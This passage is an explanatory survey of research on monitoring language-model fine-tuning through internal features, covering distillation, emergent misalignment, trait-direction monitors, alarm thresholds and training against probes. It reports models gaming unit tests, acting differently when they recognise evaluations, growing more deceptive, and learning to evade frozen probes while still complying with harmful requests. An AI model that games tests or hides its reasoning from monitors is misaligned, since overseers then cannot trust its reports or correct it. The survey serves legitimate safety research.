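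By construction, every adapter feature corresponds to some change from fine-tuning, so a researcher doesn't have to use decoder norms to decide which features are new. But the change may be trivial, such as the same computation represented in a slightly rotated direction, and the adapters miss changes to attention, which moves information between tokens. Adapters also take a lot of compute to train. One set for a 7-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on two GPUs, so adapters for 30 checkpoints would take 135 days on the same hardware.

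### Changes in feature use during distillation

In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes answers and a stronger "teacher" model scores each token, so the student learns how the teacher would have continued from the same point. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked whether the student gains features from the teacher or uses its existing ones differently. They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from each of three teachers. For each student-teacher pair, they trained one BatchTopK crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher.

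A crosscoder gives all the models one set of firing strengths, and its separate encoders are unreliable on their own. Here the two students' activations are so similar that training fixes only the sum of their encoders and leaves the difference between them close to its random starting value. Yu and colleagues' solution, the *swap readout*, feeds the same student checkpoint into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's input fixed. If $h_s$ and $h_{s'}$ are the activations of two student checkpoints on the same token, a feature's input before the threshold changes by

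$$(W_{\text{before}} + W_{\text{after}})(h_{s'} - h_s)$$

The teacher's contribution cancels, leaving only the reliable sum of the encoders, so if a feature starts or stops firing, the cause must be a change in the student. The readout also works on student checkpoints that the crosscoder was not trained on, so it could track a run without retraining the crosscoder for each new checkpoint.

On 3 million tokens, every feature that fired at least 10 times in one version of the student was also present in the other. More than 98% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features that were largely unique to them, and the student's share of these was the same before and after distillation. On a given token, however, about one in ten active features changed.

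The largest changes involved words that mark a turning point in the reasoning. After distillation from one teacher, a feature that fires on "Wait" fired 35% less often in the student, and a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. The teacher used the first feature 34% less and the second 52% more than the original student did, so the student had become more like its teacher.

The finding that the student gained no features is weaker than it sounds, because joint reconstruction favours shared features. In the *Delta-Crosscoder* tests, ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders missed about half of the narrow changes. Distillation also changed the student very little in some settings. With the teacher that had the least effect, the student's next-token predictions before and after distillation diverged by only 0.008 on average, a tenth of the divergence with the teacher that had the most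 effect.

The evidence that changes in use matter is better, because Yu and colleagues tested it by intervening. Before distillation, developers often warm up the student by training it on answers the teacher has written. In a separate experiment with another student and teacher, the warm-up also added no features but changed how often existing ones fired. The researchers added this change to the activations of a student that had skipped the warm-up, and removed it from those of a student that had completed the warm-up. As a control, they shuffled which features received which change. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

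| Student | Unmodified | Feature change added or removed | Shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled directly | 18.6% | 21.3% (added) | 15.9% |
| Warmed up, then distilled | 21.9% | 19.2% (removed) | 23.4% |

One intervention raised accuracy by 2.7 points and the other lowered it by the same amount, which is most of the gap between the two students. The 95% intervals exclude zero but are wide, from 0.5 to 6.0 points for the gain and from 0.4 to 5.3 for the loss. A change in how existing features fire can affect performance even when no feature appears or disappears.

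These results may not hold for other kinds of fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on solutions from a separate, stronger model produced many features specific to the fine-tuned model. The warm-up used by Yu and colleagues had answers from the same teacher on the same kind of problem, so the student may have had less new to learn.

### Feature comparisons in production models

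Anthropic has compared feature activity across post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, in Claude models it later released. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Hua's summary of the main finding in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations over post-training, and features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, also fired more often.

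The researchers then tested whether these features affected behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the features fired on a series of emails designed to lure the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of its behaviour. The suppression results are stronger evidence than a rise in activity alone, because they link the features to the model's behaviour.

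Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The model also mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, though the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. These findings do not show when in training the model learned to make this distinction.

Anthropic seems to have made such monitoring more systematic for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the model's alignment assessment, an automated pipeline identified features for concepts such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers), deception, evaluation awareness and distress, then checked transcripts sampled periodically during post-training. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the same summary, says the dictionary came from a single post-training snapshot,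 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Because the dictionary is frozen, it may miss concepts that form later.

Transcripts from different stages of training raise another problem, because the text changes along with the model. Suppose a deception feature has an average activation of 0.10 when an early checkpoint processes its own transcripts, and 0.30 when a late checkpoint processes its own. The late model might represent deception more strongly, or it might simply have written more text that activates the feature. Running the early checkpoint on the late transcripts would help separate these explanations. If the feature's average activation in that run were 0.25, 0.15 of the 0.20 increase would come from the text and only 0.05 from a change in how the model processes it. Both changes could matter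 for safety, but anyone who reads the transcripts should also be able to see the change in the text.

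## Deciding when a change should raise an alarm

Any training run changes thousands of features, and most of the changes are harmless. To use the record as a warning, a developer needs a rule for which changes are unusual enough to investigate, and a way to find out whether they matter. Different studies have used parts of the following procedure, though apparently nobody has yet run all of it on matched lineages:

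1. Choose a number to follow for each lineage, such as how often the feature fires, how strongly it fires, or its causal effect on chosen prompts.
2. Measure that number in benign training runs to find its normal range.
3. Flag any feature that leaves its range in the run being monitored.
4. Read the passages that activate each flagged feature and label it.
5. Add the feature's direction to the model's activations (steering), or remove it (ablation), and see whether the model's behaviour changes.
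6. Run behavioural tests aimed at whatever the feature seems to do.

### Setting a normal range

Firing rate and strength are the easiest numbers to follow, because they need only a fixed sample of text. A causal effect is more informative about behaviour, but a developer can calculate it only for behaviour they already know how to measure.

The normal range of feature change has to come from benign runs because harmless fine-tuning changes features too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) applies the same principle to behaviour. It counts a failure as having emerged only if fine-tuning raises its rate significantly, and by more than the model drifts under benign fine-tuning.

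Suppose that across 20 benign runs, a feature fires on an average of 0.22% of tokens at step 40, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. If it fires on 0.31% of tokens at step 40 of the monitored run, its rate is 4.5 standard deviations above the benign average. The comparison should use the same step in every run because harmless drift also grows with training. If the developer matches separately trained dictionaries in the monitored run, they should do the same in the benign runs, so that the benign range includes the matching errors that a same-checkpoint control would reveal.

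The next choice is how far outside the range a feature must go to raise an alarm. *IR³* (2026), a method for finding the features behind reward hacking, uses a threshold of two standard deviations above a feature's typical level. That may suit a one-off diagnosis but is too loose for monitoring a whole dictionary. If harmless readings are normally distributed, about 2.3% of them will exceed the threshold, which means about 373 false alarms at every checkpoint for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

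A developer could instead flag a feature only when its reading exceeds all its readings from benign runs. With 20 benign runs, a harmless 21st run has a 1 in 21 chance of giving the highest reading, so this rule would still flag 4.8% of harmless features. Reaching 0.1% would take 999 benign runs. To reach it with fewer, the developer has to assume a shape for the distribution of benign readings, and the false-flag rate will be higher than calculated if extreme readings are more common than that shape implies.

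### How many false flags to expect

Tracking 16,384 features over 40 checkpoints takes 655,360 tests. If each test has a 0.1% chance of flagging a harmless change, there will be about 655 false flags. If ten other features each raise one real flag, only 1.5% of the flags will be real. Tracking only 50 known features takes 2,000 tests and produces about two false flags.

Even two false flags per run is a lot for an alarm that stops training. If the tests were independent, about 86% of harmless runs would raise at least one. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-flag rate per test of 0.0025% for the short list and about 0.000008% for the full dictionary. On a normal curve, those rates correspond to thresholds of 4.1 and 5.2 standard deviations. A change must therefore be larger to raise an alarm when the full dictionary is tested, so the alarm may come later.

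Requiring a feature to be out of range at two checkpoints in a row would cut the 655 false flags to fewer than one if errors were independent. But after a wrong match, a lineage may stay out of range at every later checkpoint. The rule also delays every alarm by one checkpoint.

The short list contains only features that somebody has already connected with a problem, so a behaviour that works through other features will not raise an alarm. A reasonable compromise is to pause the run only for changes in short-listed features, and to use the full dictionary only to rank features for review. The ranking will still include many harmless changes, which take time to review but do not interrupt training.

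### How OpenAI found the toxic persona feature

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment began with such a ranking. Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer over 136 billion tokens, with 64 features active per token. For the ranking, they ran 44 questions through the original GPT-4o and nine fine-tuned copies. One copy was trained on insecure code, and the other eight on obviously wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance.

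They then narrowed the top 1,000 features to ten. They first steered with each one at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they searched for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect. Subtracting these ten from the misaligned models also reduced the misalignment.

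The strongest of the ten features was the toxic persona feature. In pretraining text, it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat transcripts, it fires on offensive passages and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially jailbreaks that have the model play an unrestricted character. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

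Wang and colleagues also found a reason why fine-tuning would strengthen the toxic persona. Steering the original model towards the persona lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. A developer could check whether this steering lowers the loss on a dataset before fine-tuning on it.

The causal evidence is good. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their original rates. Fine-tuning also suppressed features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant, so an alarm should cover falls as well as rises.

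Steering tests should include a comparison with random directions, since adding any large vector can disrupt a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a matched random control as mandatory. It also extracts its persona directions before training any misaligned model, as a developer would have to do to have them ready for a new run.

The ranking used questions already known to reveal the misalignment. To test whether these questions were necessary, Wang and colleagues ranked the features again using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona came 58th, and three sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A person reading the top 100 of 2.1 million features would have found all four. However, two of the ten causal features were outside the top 1,000. The steering step still requires a way to recognise bad behaviour, and the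 researchers do not know how well it would work for a behaviour nobody has thought to measure.

### Whether the feature rose before the behaviour

Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. They had used some of the same models to select the feature, which weakens this result. The evidence for early warning comes from separate runs, in which they varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. The feature's activation rose substantially when 5% of the examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health and 75% for code.

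These were separate models at the end of training, so they show that the feature can detect a smaller amount of bad data than the 44 questions can. They do not show how many training steps of extra warning, if any, the feature would give within a run. A developer who stopped every run in which the feature rose would also have stopped the 5% runs, which ended with no measured misalignment. It is unclear whether those were false alarms, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture can pass the usual questions and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its training data.

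A reward-hacking experiment gives better evidence that the toxic persona feature can detect what the questions miss. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on unit tests, for example by skipping or modifying them. The model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

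The feature also missed some bad behaviour. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on human-written answers sometimes gave misaligned answers, many of them barely coherent, while the feature was mostly inactive. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, but a developer monitoring only that feature would have received no warning.

In one experiment, researchers tracked a feature associated with misalignment while fine-tuning a misaligned model on secure code or good health advice. The misalignment almost disappeared within 35 steps. The feature's activation also fell, but after the health training it did not return to its level before the model became misaligned. The remaining activation might reflect misalignment that the test questions no longer detected.

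Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew the behaviour, a language model could easily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that future work track internal measures alongside behaviour throughout fine-tuning, with matched benign controls.

### Monitoring seven fixed directions

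Nghiem and colleagues did follow both internal measures and behaviour, without using features for their main method. Their seven trait directions come from the starting model, so there is nothing to match. If $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, scaled to length 1, and $\bar h^{(k)}$ is the average activation at checkpoint $k$ over their 115 neutral prompts, the model's drift along that trait is

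$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t$$

They divided the seven drift values by the length of the starting activation and used the results to predict the rate of misaligned answers. Their main predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They fitted one for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using runs on four datasets that included insecure code, bad medical advice and harmless maths. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm if it predicted a rate above that threshold.

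The test used 36 new runs on three other datasets, with 13 checkpoints each. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). It did far better than most of the alternatives:

| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
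| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Sparse autoencoder, version with fewest misses | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Sparse autoencoder, version with highest AUC | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |

This is the best evidence so far for a simple alternative to feature tracking, but the sparse autoencoder was a weak competitor. It had 256 features for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, whereas most dictionaries have many more features than dimensions. Each autoencoder took a few seconds to train. The researchers froze them and did not track feature lineages.

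They also averaged the activations over all the prompts before passing them through the encoder, which can hide a feature that fires on only a few prompts. Suppose a feature fires only when its input exceeds 1, with a strength equal to the excess, and its input is 5 on one prompt and 0 on nine others. Its average firing strength is (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4. But its input on the averaged activation is 0.5, so it does not fire.

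The autoencoder with the highest AUC ranked checkpoints almost as well as the seven traits did. It fell short mainly because it predicted rates below 6% for many dangerous checkpoints, which a lower alarm threshold might partly fix. Seven well-chosen directions beat a small, frozen dictionary in this comparison, but it did not include a full-sized dictionary or a short list of known features.

The monitor's accuracy depends on whether its fitting data includes similar misbehaviour. The two test datasets that produced misalignment contained risky financial advice and subtle misinformation, some of it medical, so they resembled the fitting data. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the fitting data and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for LLaMA and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. In another test, they replaced all three advice datasets with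 one that encouraged reckless behaviour in extreme sports, and the monitor missed only 7.6%. Without the sports data, it missed 68%.

### Lead time and the benign control

Lead time is the step at which the behaviour crosses the danger threshold minus the step at which the alarm first sounds:

$$\text{lead time} = T_{\text{danger}} - T_{\text{alarm}}$$

An alarm should count only if it uses checkpoints available at the time, which rules out a crosscoder trained on the whole run. Nghiem and colleagues measured lead time in the 24 test runs that became dangerous. The alarm came before the behaviour in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The average lead was 0.4 steps, far less than the 10 steps between checkpoints, and alarms ranged from 20 steps early to 10 steps late. On risky financial advice, the average lead was 10 steps for LLaMA and 3.3 for Qwen.

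Much of this spread could be noise in the behavioural test. The model answered each of 72 questions once at each checkpoint, so the 6% threshold lies between four and five misaligned answers. If the true rate were 6%, the count would typically vary by about two through chance.

The researchers trained the monitor to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so there is little reason to expect it to warn early. Training it to predict the rate 20 steps later, or setting the alarm at 4% while still defining danger as 6%, might give earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

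Nghiem and colleagues present the monitor mainly as a lightweight screen for deciding when to run behavioural tests. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, and none came in the 12 runs that stayed safe. A developer who tested behaviour only at each run's first alarm would have tested 24 checkpoints instead of 468, plus a few repeat tests where the alarm came early.

To check that the monitor wasn't just detecting fine-tuning, they used the extreme-sports dataset. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to pair with the reckless one. They fine-tuned each model on either the reckless or the safe answers. The reckless answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the safe ones less than 0.5%.

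Harmless training still caused the models to drift substantially. Training LLaMA on safe answers caused 72% as much drift as training it on reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. Four of its six misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

### Where the trait monitor fails

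The monitor became much less reliable when the model or the training method differed from those used to fit it.

| Test | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New model, Phi-4 14B | 0% | 7.4% |
| New model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after refitting on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Updating all weights instead of small added matrices | 21.7% | 0% |
| Starting from an already misaligned model | 100% | 0% |

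The Phi-4 result shows that a monitor can sometimes transfer to another model, but the Qwen result shows that a developer can't assume it will. When training updated all the weights, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, but it underestimated the misalignment. Most of the drift had happened by step 10, compared with about step 60 in the runs used for fitting.

The monitor probably fails on already misaligned models partly because it measures drift from the start of the run, and a model that begins misaligned and stays that way may drift very little. Refitting the monitor didn't solve the problem. With the danger threshold at 15% or lower, it flagged every safe checkpoint. With the threshold raised to 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

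An alarm based only on movement along the main direction of drift worked poorly on longer runs, falsely flagging about 69% of checkpoints in harmless 626-step runs. When Nghiem and colleagues added the step number and the average movement per step to the alarm, and fitted it on data that included harmless long runs, false alarms fell to 2.8% for Gemma and zero for the other three models. The new alarm missed no dangerous checkpoints in long runs on risky financial advice.

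Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate given answers. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested a frozen monitor under reinforcement learning. A separate language model wrote examples of cheating and honest solutions to coding problems, and the researchers ran these through GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never cheated. They trained a small network on the resulting activations to give each token a cheating score. They then applied this network to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to cheat during 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

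The monitor flagged every cheating answer in a set of 553 responses and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 responses contained reasoning related to cheating. A developer who knows what to look for can therefore prepare a monitor before the behaviour exists. This monitor detects cheating as it happens, but it does not predict whether a model that does not yet cheat will learn to do so.

### What an early warning could buy

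The benefit of a warning depends on what a developer can do with it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) show that stopping training early can be a sufficient response. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds per model, and saved about eight checkpoints in each 40-step run. At each checkpoint, they measured how much of the coding task the model had learned and whether it was significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code.

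Seven of the runs became misaligned. Each had an earlier checkpoint with no significant misalignment, and by the last such checkpoint the model had already learned 93% of the task on average. The figure was at least 90% in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

The right stopping point varied too much between runs for a fixed rule, so each run needed its own monitoring. DeepSeek-V3.1 was safe only until step 8, and Llama-3.1-70B until step 28. Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

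Schreiber and Goldstein did this monitoring with behavioural tests alone. Each checkpoint completed 240 sentences three times, and another language model scored the 720 answers. Testing eight checkpoints and eight controls takes 11,520 answers, about a third of the 32,000 that Domingues and colleagues' full benchmark can require for a single model. When a training run is short and the misbehaviour is visible, frequent behavioural tests can replace an internal alarm.

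Early stopping does not need advance warning. If the developer has saved checkpoints, an alarm at the same step as the misbehaviour still lets them return to the last good one, losing only some computation. Advance warning matters more when a model can do harm during training, for example because it has internet access, or when it helps produce the data for later training.

Sometimes a training run has no good checkpoint to return to. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. None had a safe checkpoint with 90% of the task learned. On a separate test of truthfulness, two of the models trained on insecure code became less truthful almost immediately, one at step 3 with 5.9% of the task learned and one at step 12 with none. An early warning in these cases could save the cost of the rest of the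 run, but the developer would still have to change the data or the training method.

When a fine-tuning service doesn't give access to checkpoints, lowering the learning rate is an alternative. Fine-tuning GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

A checkpoint can also pass behavioural tests too easily. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model. An internal measure might have told these two cases apart, but Schreiber and Goldstein did not test one.

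### Training against a monitored feature

A developer who finds a harmful feature may want to train the model to keep it inactive. But the model may learn to represent the same concept in another way, so that the behaviour continues while the feature stays inactive. The feature would then be misleading, because its inactivity would suggest that the training had stopped the behaviour.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) cites Mowshowitz for this concern and reports an example. The researchers trained models against a frozen probe, a classifier that detects a concept from activations. The training loss could fall to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. New probes could still detect harmfulness, so the information remained in the activations in a form the old probe could not detect.

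Whether a monitor still detects cheating after being used in training seems to depend heavily on how the developer uses it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their reinforcement learning for 720 steps and used the frozen monitor in two ways. In the first, they added its score directly to the loss, so training could adjust the weights in whatever way lowered the score fastest. Known examples of cheating then no longer triggered the original alarm. In the second, they reduced the model's reward for tokens and answers that the monitor flagged. The monitor still detected nearly all the known examples after this training, and cheating stayed close to zero in all three runs.

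A likely reason is that the direct penalty gives the model a precise direction for moving its activations away from the monitor. A reduced reward only makes flagged answers less likely, and one way for the model to avoid being flagged is to cheat less. Cheating that the monitor misses is still rewarded, so longer training might produce it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu say they do not know whether the monitor would need updating in longer runs.

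*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found a similar difference. Toxicity remained detectable after training on preferences between answers, but adding the probe to the loss let the model partly evade the probe. The researchers could not tell whether the preference training had removed the toxic reasoning or only stopped it from reaching the output.

Others are more optimistic about training on internal representations. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against continuously updated probes reduced harmful and dishonest answers and kept harmfulness and dishonesty detectable. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that models do get around such training, but in predictable ways, each of which a suitable monitor can detect. For example, if a model starts encoding a concept differently,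 a refitted probe can find it.

These results support using internal signals in training, provided that the outcome is checked by some other method. They involve probes and similar monitors, so they don't show how a sparse autoencoder feature would respond. Training a model not to trigger a monitor also doesn't teach it what to do instead. The models trained against updated probes often gave empty, disrupted or placeholder answers to harmful requests rather than refusing them.

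A cautious developer could train against some features and keep others only for monitoring. After training, they could run known examples of the behaviour through the model, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, to check that the alarm still works. They could also train a new dictionary and use activation profiles to look for a feature that fires on the same examples as the suppressed one.

A monitor can lose value even if its output is never used in the loss or the reward. Suppose 90% of runs with a particular recipe become misaligned, and the monitor misses 5% of those but never raises a false alarm. If the developer discards every run that raises an alarm and tries again with another seed, 4.5% of all runs will be misaligned and pass, and 10% will be aligned and pass. About 31% of the passing runs will then be misaligned. Repeated alarms are a reason to change the data or the training method, because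 a run that finally passes may be a misaligned one that the monitor missed.
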